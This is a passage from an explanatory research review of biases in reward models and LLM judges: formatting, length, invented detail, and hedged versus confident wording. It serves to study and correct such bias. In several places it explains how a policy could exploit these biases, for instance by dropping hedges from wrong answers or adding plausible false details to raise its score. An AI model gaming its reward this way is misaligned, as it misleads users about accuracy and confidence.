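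The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the version with more of the feature a higher score. Researchers can compare it with the human rate, the average of the hᵢ. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the version the reward model scores higher is not the one the human majority prefers. Like the win rate, both measures depend only on which version scores higher, not by how much.

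The skew rate and the miscalibration rate can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose that people and a reward model each choose the version with jargon in 75 of 100 pairs. The model's skew rate matches the human rate, but its miscalibration rate could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how often they chose jargon in the same pairs. A reward model that scores jargon higher in answers for beginners and lower in answers for doctors might match the human skew rate and still be wrong in both cases.

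A miscalibration rate of zero, which Bharadwaj and colleagues say an ideal model would have, is too strict a target when the human judgements are noisy. If each of the three judges for a pair picks the version that most people would prefer 70% of the time, the majority of the judges will pick it only 78% of the time. A reward model that always picked the version most people would prefer would then have a miscalibration rate of 22%. The rate also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 pairs. Averaging over four reward models doesn't remove that error, because all four judged the same pairs.

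The choice of prompts affects all of these measures. Bharadwaj and colleagues used short questions from Chatbot Arena to study length, lists and jargon. For vagueness they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. People asking everyday questions might mind vagueness less, so the human rate for this feature may not apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features and found that Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model, favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of 512 prompts. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The broad set alone would have missed this preference, which may not be an error.

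### Benchmarks that vary style and correctness together

These tests show whether a feature changes the score, but not whether the change is large enough for a wrong answer to outscore a right one. An ordinary benchmark of right and wrong answers may not show this either, because the right answers may also differ in style from the wrong ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found such differences in RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models. They had a language model propose surface patterns and write a short program to test for each one, such as whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. They ran the tests on part of the data and kept only the patterns that also predicted the label in a separate part.

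In the benchmark's Focus section, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting, and most predicted a rejected answer. A reward model that simply scored long, formatted answers lower could therefore do well on Focus without judging the content. In the Safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared. In the section on following precise instructions, the program found no reliable pattern among 95 candidates, though the section could still contain patterns too subtle for such tests to detect.

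This part of the study used no reward model, so it doesn't show that any model takes these shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava's own work on text classifiers shows that models don't always rely on a strong pattern in the data. They studied models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and found that a certain combination of words multiplied the odds of one label by ten. But when they edited the combination out, the predictions of the two models they tested barely changed.

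RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues described earlier, exposes such shortcuts by presenting both the right and the wrong answer in all three styles. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's for a hypothetical reward model that adds 0.2 points for being right, 0.3 for extra detail and another 0.3 for Markdown.

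| Right answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Detailed | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Detailed with Markdown | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

This reward model gets six of the nine comparisons right, or 67%. It fails all three in the upper right, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The overall figure doesn't show this failure, even though these cases matter most for stylistic bias. A reward model that scored only style would also get 0% in the upper right and 100% in the lower left. It would have to guess on the diagonal, where the styles match, so accuracy there shows whether a model can recognise a right answer at all.

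A reward model that penalised length and Markdown would do very well in the upper right, where the right answer is always the plainer one, and would make its mistakes in the lower left. A high score in the upper right therefore doesn't prove neutrality, and the difference between the two corners is a better sign of bias than either figure alone. A detailed answer also contains more claims than a concise one, so the benchmark can't fully separate a preference for length from a preference for information.

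### Searching for unsuspected biases

Each of these methods starts with a feature that someone has already thought of. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time, often gives higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words, a feature few people would have thought to test.

This finding came from an automated search on 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or for an opinion on a political figure. For each topic, a language model wrote prompts and six small or medium-sized models answered them. Another language model read groups of answers and their scores, then proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The program tested each proposed feature by rewriting answers to include it. It kept the features that raised the reward model's score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an LLM judge, rated unfavorably.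 A language model then wrote variations on those features, and the process repeated for five rounds.

The search can move beyond its first guesses, as the spacing result shows. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the program proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Adding them lowered the score by 0.40 points on average, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41, although Claude preferred the oddly spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared on most, but not all, topics where users wanted a conversational answer in plain text.

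The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. They included ending with "Hope this helps!", adding explanations in brackets and opening with a claim to be objective. The researchers tested all 17 on new prompts, with three rewriters and a strict threshold for significance. For 10 candidates, both the reward model's preference and Claude's dislike met that threshold. The other seven candidates may be chance findings, or real effects too small for the test to detect.

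One candidate, an uncited quotation from an official, appeared in answers about events that never happened. The researchers suspected that it was part of a wider preference for invented detail, so they also tested a broader description that they wrote by hand. Adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.52 points on average. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labellers would choose the false version 93% of the time with that lead, but Claude chose it in only 16% of comparisons. The preference is about substance as much as style, since specific details make an answer look well informed, and it seems far more serious than a preference for extra spaces.

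Wang and colleagues tested what the search might miss by adding artificial bonuses to a reward model's scores for answers with known features. They tested three features, including lists and openings such as "Sure". The language model could propose the right feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share didn't, so the search can easily overlook features that are missing from the sampled answers. The success rates are rough because each comes from only 10 trials.

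A larger limitation is the reliance on an LLM judge. The search keeps a feature only if Claude judges it undesirable, so it can't find a bias that Claude shares. This is a concern for tone because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges, including an earlier Claude model, chose flattering answers much more often than people did. Wang and colleagues checked the final candidates by hand, which removes false alarms but can't recover a bias that the search has already discarded.

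He and colleagues instead trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. This explainer reads two answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might have helped the higher-scoring one. A second model tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the proposal is right, the first edit should raise that answer's score and the second should lower the other's. The researchers then trained the explainer further on proposals that passed both tests.

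Even after this training, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. That is better than chance, since about 25% would pass if each edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Explanations from GPT-4o, which had no such training, passed 35% to 38% of the time.

He and colleagues used the explainer on 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older open reward model. After filtering out explanations that failed the tests and merging similar ones, they arrived at six potential biases:

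- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished or technical language
- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning related matters that the user didn't ask about
- using more decisive wording
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

The last two seem to conflict, since one makes an answer sound more certain and the other makes it sound more careful. They could both be real, because a reward model might favour anything that makes an answer seem expert. However, the example of the last one adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that has no basis in the question, so it changes the answer's content as well as its tone. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest what to test next but too few to show how common these preferences are. The researchers used the list to make new training data for reducing the biases.

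*BiasScope* (2026) describes a program that searches for biases in LLM judges. The program alters answers to exploit known biases, collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes, and has a second language model look through them for signs of new biases. A judge's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, so the program tests each proposed bias before adding it to the list of known ones.

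## Lists, headers, bold text, emojis and length

Most evaluators that researchers have tested favour bold text and lists. Some favour emojis and exclamation marks, while others penalise them. Length is the oldest and best-studied of these features. Early reward models tended to reward padding, but several newer ones penalise it.

### Seven evaluators and six features

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each evaluator preferred the answer with the feature in Zhang and colleagues' neutrality test, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr first appeared in 2023 and the other five in 2024, so these results are for an earlier generation of evaluators.

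| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B (pairwise) | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
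| OffsetBias-RM (scalar) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr (DPO) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

A neutral evaluator would usually score between 43% and 57%. Only four of the 42 figures are in that range; 27 are above it and 11 are below.

Bold text has the most uniform effect. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of comparisons, OffsetBias-RM in 77.5%, and four other open models in more than 95%. The exception was Zephyr, which chose it in only 37.5%.

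Most of the evaluators favoured lists too, but two of these figures don't match Zhang and colleagues' own breakdown into wins, ties and losses. For GPT-4 Turbo, the breakdown gives 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses. Counting each tie as half a win, that makes 71%, not 75.75%. GPT-4 Turbo rated most of these pairs equal but almost always chose the list when it did choose. For Zephyr, the main results give 50% and the breakdown gives 82%. The breakdown has the same 82% for Skywork-Critic, so one entry may be a copying error, and it's unclear whether Zephyr favoured lists at all.

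The evaluators disagreed most about emojis, with win rates from 15% for FsfairX to 97.25% for Skywork-Critic. Three favoured them, three penalised them and ArmoRM was close to neutral. All of them judged the same pairs, so the spread comes from the evaluators themselves. Ties lowered the pairwise model's win rate to 70.5%, as it called 44% of the pairs equal and chose the version without the emoji in only 7.5%.

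A rate far below 50% also indicates bias. ArmoRM chose the answer with a link only 27% of the time, so it penalised links about as strongly as Skywork-Critic rewarded them. Zhang and colleagues describe ArmoRM as less biased because it scores several qualities that have little to do with format, and they name bold text as its remaining problem. They also say FsfairX shows no bias on emojis, although it chose the answer without them in 85% of pairs. They seem to count only a preference for a feature as a bias. A policy trained on ArmoRM's scores could learn to leave out links even when a user asks for sources.

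ArmoRM still does fairly well if we count deviations both above and below 50%. Its six rates are on average 19 percentage points from 50%, compared with 35 for GPT-4 Turbo and 37 for Skywork-Critic. Zephyr's average is 16 points if its list figure is 50%, or 21 if it is 82%. But these averages can hide a strong preference, such as ArmoRM's 98% rate for bold text.

Retraining can also weaken one formatting preference while strengthening another. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several other biases, chose bold text less often than FsfairX (77.5% compared with 95.5%) but lists more often (84% compared with 68.5%).

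### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues found in their tests that the preference for bold text persists in at least one strong newer reward model, Skywork-V2-8B from 2025.

LLM judges also still favour formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared Markdown answers with plain prose that had the same content, and showed each pair in both orders so that the order couldn't affect the result. On a scale where zero means no preference, two Google models scored +0.76 and +0.72, a Claude model +0.68 and a Llama model +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10. The effect of order, which earlier research on LLM judges had emphasised, was at most 0.04 for any model.

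For scalar reward models, RM-Bench gives an idea of how much formatting and length matter when they compete with correctness. As *Patterning in Practice* explains, the benchmark's comparisons count as Easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style, as Normal when the styles match and as Hard when the wrong answer is more elaborate. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report these accuracies for three reward models:

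| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

INF-ORM, the best model on RewardBench in December 2025, has 70 billion parameters, while GRM has 2 billion. INF-ORM is better at recognising right answers in all three columns, but the gap between its Easy and Hard scores is 40 percentage points, almost the same as GRM's 41. When the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, even INF-ORM does little better than chance. In this small sample, the larger model is more accurate but not much less sensitive to style.

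The source answers in RM-Bench are long and use Markdown, and a language model rewrote them to produce the plainer versions. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the rewriting, for instance if the shorter version of a right answer leaves out a step that made it convincing.

Researchers know less about headers than about bold text or lists. The neutrality test didn't include headers, and RM-Bench and *Judging the Judges* add or remove them along with other Markdown, so neither isolates the effect of headers. The weight LMSYS estimated for headers describes human voters, not reward models. Ravuru and Srivastava found that headers help predict the label in the Factuality section of RewardBench 2, but they didn't test a reward model in that part of their study.

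### Whether structure helps the reader

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that evaluators chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15%.

If the same reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people in 15%, then people chose the structured answer in between 74.5% and 95.5% of pairs. The human rate is lowest if the model chose structure and people chose prose in every disagreement, which gives 89.5 − 15 = 74.5%. It is highest if people chose structure in all of the 10.5% of pairs where the model chose prose. In the remaining 4.5% of pairs where they disagreed, the model must then have chosen structure and people prose, which gives 89.5 + 10.5 − 4.5 = 95.5%.

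Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose structured responses about as often as people did. When they retrained the models to favour structure less, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Judged against human choices, the original models so had little bias towards structure to remove.

Whether structure helped readers remains open. The questions were single sentences, and many such questions have answers that divide naturally into items. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the original answer already lists three benefits of exercise, and the rewrite only numbers them. The numbering makes the items easier to pick out without losing any content.

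The participants may also have relied on layout as a shortcut, as the reward models did. Their instructions were to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the answers. Those instructions and the short time limit could each have made them give layout more weight than usual. If labellers in general judge by layout, a reward model can closely match their judgments by learning to do the same.

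*Judging the Judges* offers some evidence for the shortcut. Two annotators compared 30 of its pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The paper concludes that the judges' preference is a bias and doesn't reflect an advantage in readability. That seems right for the judge at 97%, but with only 30 pairs the annotators' average could be off by as much as 18 points in either direction, which is too imprecise to say much about the judge at 73%.

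The annotators' 57% also conflicts less with the results from Bharadwaj and colleagues than it first appears to. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the majority of three people, which exaggerates a preference that individuals hold only mildly. If each person independently chooses structure with probability p, and p is the same for every pair, the majority chooses it with probability

3p² − 2p³

A majority rate of 74.5% requires a p of only about 0.67, which is well within the uncertainty around 57%. Both studies are therefore compatible with a moderate human preference for formatted answers, perhaps around two people in three. A judge that chooses Markdown 97% of the time has a much stronger preference.

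People also sometimes reject long, formatted answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of answers from Arena data. In each pair, the human voter preferred the shorter answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always favours long, formatted answers would fail every pair. Because the benchmark includes only pairs in which the shorter answer won, it doesn't show how common such votes are, and a reward model that always favoured short, plain answers would do extremely well on it.

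More votes of this kind probably won't resolve the question, since a vote only records which answer someone liked. A better test would give people the same content as prose and as a list, then measure how quickly they find a particular fact, how much they understand and whether they notice an error. If the list helped on those measures, a higher score for it would be justified even if we don't trust people's taste. If it only made errors harder to notice, agreement with human voters would be a poor reason to score it higher.

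Formatting bias is a more serious concern when the well-formatted answer is false. Shinoda and colleagues compare two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One is correct, while the other is longer, uses bold text and invents a special "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. This is a single example and the difference is tiny, but best-of-n sampling would still return the false answer.

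### Length, from reward to penalty

Length was the first of these preferences to attract much research. Shinoda and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 paper by Singhal and others, for the finding that reward models tend to score long answers higher regardless of how helpful they are. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite it for a correlation between length and the labels in preference data. Because of this early research, "length bias" almost always means a preference for long answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' own results, the preference for length is much weaker than the one for structure, with the more verbose answer winning 60.1% of pairs.

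Fein and colleagues tested length in 2026 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Mathematics suits this test because a correct solution can be short or long. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so length gave little help in telling them apart. The researchers then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solutions with more explanation and context, making them at least two or three times as long but keeping the final answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

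They measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after this padding:

| Reward model | Original correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
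| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the older model, shows the traditional bias toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they had similar lengths, and its accuracy rose to 83.7% only because the correct solution was now longer than the incorrect one. It would therefore score well on a benchmark where correct answers happen to be longer.

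The four newer models show the opposite pattern. Each chose the wrong solution more often after the padding, though none did so in most pairs. AllenAI-Llama-8B's error rate rose from 18.8% to 43.8%, so the padding made it switch from the right solution to the wrong one in at least a quarter of all pairs. Fein and colleagues report that developers trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for verbose answers, and they think such efforts can overcorrect.

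A reward model may be right to penalize padding, since someone who wants to know how many apples are left would probably rather read 171 words than 477. Under the correctness standard, the penalty is an error only when a correct solution loses to a wrong one.

Fein and colleagues don't report checking the padded solutions, so some of the lower scores may reflect errors or confusing steps that the small language model introduced when it tripled the length of a calculation. They also lengthened only correct solutions, so the results don't show whether padding would raise or lower the score of a wrong one.

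The penalty may also be limited to certain kinds of text. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padding in mathematics, but across the varied answers in RewardBench 2 its scores correlated positively with length (+0.27), as did DeBERTa's (+0.61). Among 64 answers to the same prompt, where the topic doesn't vary, the correlations were much weaker, averaging 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Whether a model appears to reward length therefore depends on what the extra words contain and which answers researchers compare.

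### Why length and format are hard to separate

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgements mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer z to a prompt x into two parts:

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x)

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt.

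Researchers had a GPT-4 model from November 2023 compare its own ordinary answers with altered versions. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly to ordinary answers with about the same information mass. When the researchers asked only for more detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. Together, these results suggest that the model didn't judge answers by length alone.

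But conditional entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether the information is useful or true. An invented statistic is hard to predict, so it can add as much information mass as a real one. Pasting an answer three times is also crude padding that any judge should notice, and a judge that rejects it might still favour the less obvious padding that language models normally write.

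The formula also has no term for formatting. A 300-word answer under four headings has more words, more information and more formatting than an 80-word paragraph, and a higher score could come from any of the three. Deleting the headings isolates the effect of formatting fairly well, but isolating the effect of length is much harder. Even the careful rewrites by Fein and colleagues added explanation as well as words.

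Results for FsfairX show that ordinary comparisons can be misleading about which features a reward model favours. On RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues found that it was right 90.8% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. This gap probably doesn't reflect a preference for exclamation marks, because when Zhang and colleagues removed only the exclamation marks in their neutrality test, FsfairX scored the version that had them higher in just 28.5% of pairs. Most likely, exclamation marks tend to appear in answers that FsfairX scores highly for other reasons, such as length. Its accuracy was 95.1% when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter.

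Adjusting for length runs into the same difficulty. Elaborate answers are also longer, so an adjustment based only on length can take away points they earned for their formatting or information. One method that Shinoda and colleagues tested estimates how FsfairX's scores vary with length and subtracts that variation. It raised the model's Hard score on RM-Bench from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered its Easy score from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the model went from favouring elaborate answers to penalising them.

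RM-Bench could separate some of these effects if researchers reported its comparisons individually. Comparing a concise answer with a detailed plain one mostly tests length and information together, while comparing a detailed plain answer with its Markdown version mostly tests format. The Hard score averages these two comparisons with a third in which both length and format change, so a low score could come from a preference for longer, more detailed answers or from a preference for Markdown.

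## Confident and hedged answers

Adding "I'm not sure, but" to an answer changes how far a reader should trust its claims, while removing bold text does not change those claims. It is therefore harder to say when a preference about tone is an error than when a preference about formatting is. Research also tends to fail to distinguish three kinds of wording. A plain statement, such as "It's Nouakchott", expresses neither certainty nor doubt. A strengthener expresses certainty, as in "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", and a hedge expresses doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". Vague wording, which avoids a commitment without admitting doubt, is a separate feature. A reward model that scores "certain" above "not sure" could be rewarding certainty, penalising doubt or doing both, and only a comparison with the plain statement can show which.

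### The early evidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, made that comparison with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, the older reward model in the length test by Fein and colleagues. They scored 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, using 30 phrases that language models commonly produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for strengtheners, which express emphatic certainty, and −1.86 for hedges. Relative to plain statements, strengtheners therefore lowered the average score by 3.21 points and hedges lowered it by 5.89.

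The researchers then looked for the source of this penalty in four preference datasets used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, while strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, labellers chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. They chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

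The direction of these figures supports them, but the differences are small and don't isolate the wording. If plain text leads strengthened text by 9% and strengthened text leads hedged text by 8%, plain text should lead hedged text by about 17%, so the pairs probably differ in other ways too. One collection is named "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that not all the labels came from people. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 9% lead justifies a bonus of less than 0.2 points, so something other than a simple majority in the labels must explain most of the gap of nearly six points. The cause may be that short answers about capitals look little like the training data.

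The same paper tested how readers respond to the three kinds of wording. Twenty-five participants saw difficult questions about capitals, along with the opening words of an answer from Marvin, an imaginary AI agent, and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time after a strengthener or a plain statement, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. These readers treated an answer with no expression of confidence as a confident one. A penalty on doubt can therefore make an assistant seem overconfident even if the reward model dislikes strengtheners, because dropping hedges is enough to make its answers sound confident.

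Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. For one group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These participants averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when Marvin's wording matched his accuracy again. Another group saw five correct answers with undeserved hedges. They averaged only 66% at first but recovered to 98%. In this game, unwarranted confidence harmed later decisions more than unwarranted hedging did, though the groups were small and entirely from the United States.

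### LLM judges and numerical confidence

LLM judges tend to rank the three kinds of wording in the same order. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added strengtheners or hedges to the answers, and people checked the edits. The judges saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the given answer was correct, so a hedge should not have changed the verdict.

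Llama-3-8B, the smallest open model, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90.1% when they had a strengthener and 47.8% when they had a hedge. It rejected 46.8% of wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged, but it improved only because it rejected hedged answers whether they were right or wrong. Llama-3-70B's acceptance of correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. The effect was generally smaller in larger models, although the paper also describes GPT-4o as lacking robustness. In a separate experiment, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers made judges switch more than 30% of their preferences to a weaker model.

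Hedges didn't sway the human judges in the same study. This is compatible with the preference data, where people chose the better text, because a reader can accept that a hedged answer is correct and still prefer a direct one.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to confidence expressed in numbers instead of words. They made two copies of each answer from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. One copy ended with "Confidence:" and a random whole number from 0 to 3, the other with a number from 7 to 10. A prompt explained the scale. ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model, consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the benchmark had marked the answer as rejected. The other reward models tested did the same to varying degrees. When preferred answers had low numbers and rejected answers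 had high ones, the models chose far more rejected answers than before. The preference for high numbers was weaker but still present without the prompt.

The models are right to favour a high confidence number on a good answer, so the error is that they also favour it on a bad one. Some rejected answers, though, may have been less helpful rather than false. A more basic limitation is that the test compares high confidence with low confidence but never with the same answer without a number, so it can't show whether the models reward certainty or penalise doubt.

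### Hedging a correct answer

By 2026, reward models were much better at recognising correct answers, so researchers could ask whether hedging affects scores more than correctness does. Fein and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared scores for the same answer when it was introduced with "The answer is..." and with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". In their ideal ranking, direct correct answers score highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

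The five reward models often violated this ordering. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged. The table gives this fall for each model. It also gives the range, across the four datasets, of how often a hedged wrong answer beat the same answer without the hedge, which should happen at least half the time.

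| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7–38.9% | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8–10.3% | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3–23.9% | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6–62.6% | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7–10.0% | 0.350 |

On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher than a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs, so in most pairs hedging lowered the score more than correctness raised it.

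DeBERTa has the smallest fall in accuracy, although it penalised hedges heavily in the capitals test. The first column makes it look less sensitive to hedges than it is, because a model with little ability to recognise correct answers has little accuracy to lose. But its preference for direct answers was also weaker here than in the capitals test. When two copies of a correct answer differed only in the hedge, it chose the direct copy between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the dataset and on whether it could answer the question. Average penalties from one set of phrases and questions evidently don't carry over to another.

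The last column comes from a separate test. The researchers added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They also recorded whether the reward model picked the correct answer when no option had a confidence label. A well-calibrated model would favour high confidence on questions it got right and lower confidence on those it got wrong. The correlation between favoured confidence level and correctness was 0.35 at best and practically zero for DeBERTa. Removing the associated direction from the models' internal representations raised the best correlation only to 0.386, although a similar projection greatly reduced the penalty on hedged wording.

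AllenAI-Llama-8B is a partial exception. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its preference for directness depended, as it should, on whether it could identify the correct answer. It preferred the direct copy of that answer 84.6% of the time when it could and 23.5% of the time when it couldn't. On the mathematics questions, it preferred the direct copy more than 99% of the time in both cases.

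### How much a hedge should cost

Hedging makes a right answer less useful and a wrong one less harmful, and the scoring in the Marvin game quantifies both effects. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking the answer up. If people always rely on direct answers and always look up hedged ones, a direct right answer is worth 1, any hedged answer is worth 0 and a direct wrong answer is worth −1. These values satisfy the required ordering, with hedged right and hedged wrong answers tied.

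The hedge loses a point when the answer is right and saves a point when it's wrong, so it helps whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. If relying on a wrong answer loses k points, that threshold becomes k / (k + 1). For a drug dose with k = 9, the assistant should hedge unless it is at least 90% sure.

The ordering doesn't specify such amounts, so it is a weak requirement. A reward model could subtract 2 points for hedging a right answer and add 0.1 for hedging a wrong one. It would still satisfy the ordering as long as hedged right answers scored at least as high as hedged wrong ones. But a policy would gain from hedging only when its answer had less than a 5% chance of being right.

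A fixed penalty is worse still. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts 1 point for any hedge. A policy has an answer with a 30% chance of being right:

- stated directly, it earns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points on average
- stated with a hedge, it earns 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 points

The direct version would lead by one point even if the chance of being right were 1%. An admission of ignorance that scored 0 would also lose to the guess. Suppose instead that a hedged right answer scores 1.5 and a hedged wrong one 0.5, while direct answers still score 2 and 0. At a 30% chance of being right, the hedged version averages 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.8 points and beats the direct version, which averages 0.6. At 80%, the hedged version averages 1.3 points and loses to the direct version, which averages 1.6. Training then rewards the policy for hedging when it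 is probably wrong and for being direct when it is probably right.

To assign this second set of scores, however, the reward model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fein and colleagues require their ordering only of a reward model "with capability on a task". This limit is sensible, but it excludes the questions on which hedging matters most. If labellers favour correct answers, a reward model that can't identify them may still predict labellers' choices better by penalising hedges, because hedged answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. But a policy trained on those scores can raise them by removing the hedge from a wrong answer without correcting it.

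A reward model could instead favour hedges on questions that are difficult for it, as AllenAI-Llama-8B appears to do on PlausibleQA. This works only if the same questions are difficult for the policy. If the policy can reliably answer a question but the reward model can't verify the answer, the policy would learn to hedge needlessly, and more training questions wouldn't correct this. If the reward model can verify the answer but the policy is guessing, a lucky direct answer would earn full reward. This would average out over many questions if wrong guesses were penalised enough.

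### Training a policy to state its confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO that avoid the need for an answer key. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on preferred and rejected answers with high (h) and low (l) confidence scores attached. Its loss for each pair is

−log sigmoid(r(chosen, h) − r(chosen, l)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, l) − r(rejected, h))

This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is. It strips the stated confidence from the policy's answer, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

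adjusted reward = r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, m is a running average of recent scores, and w is 2 in the main experiments. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8.

The table shows the results for Llama3-8B when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0 is ideal. Each cell gives calibration error, then accuracy.

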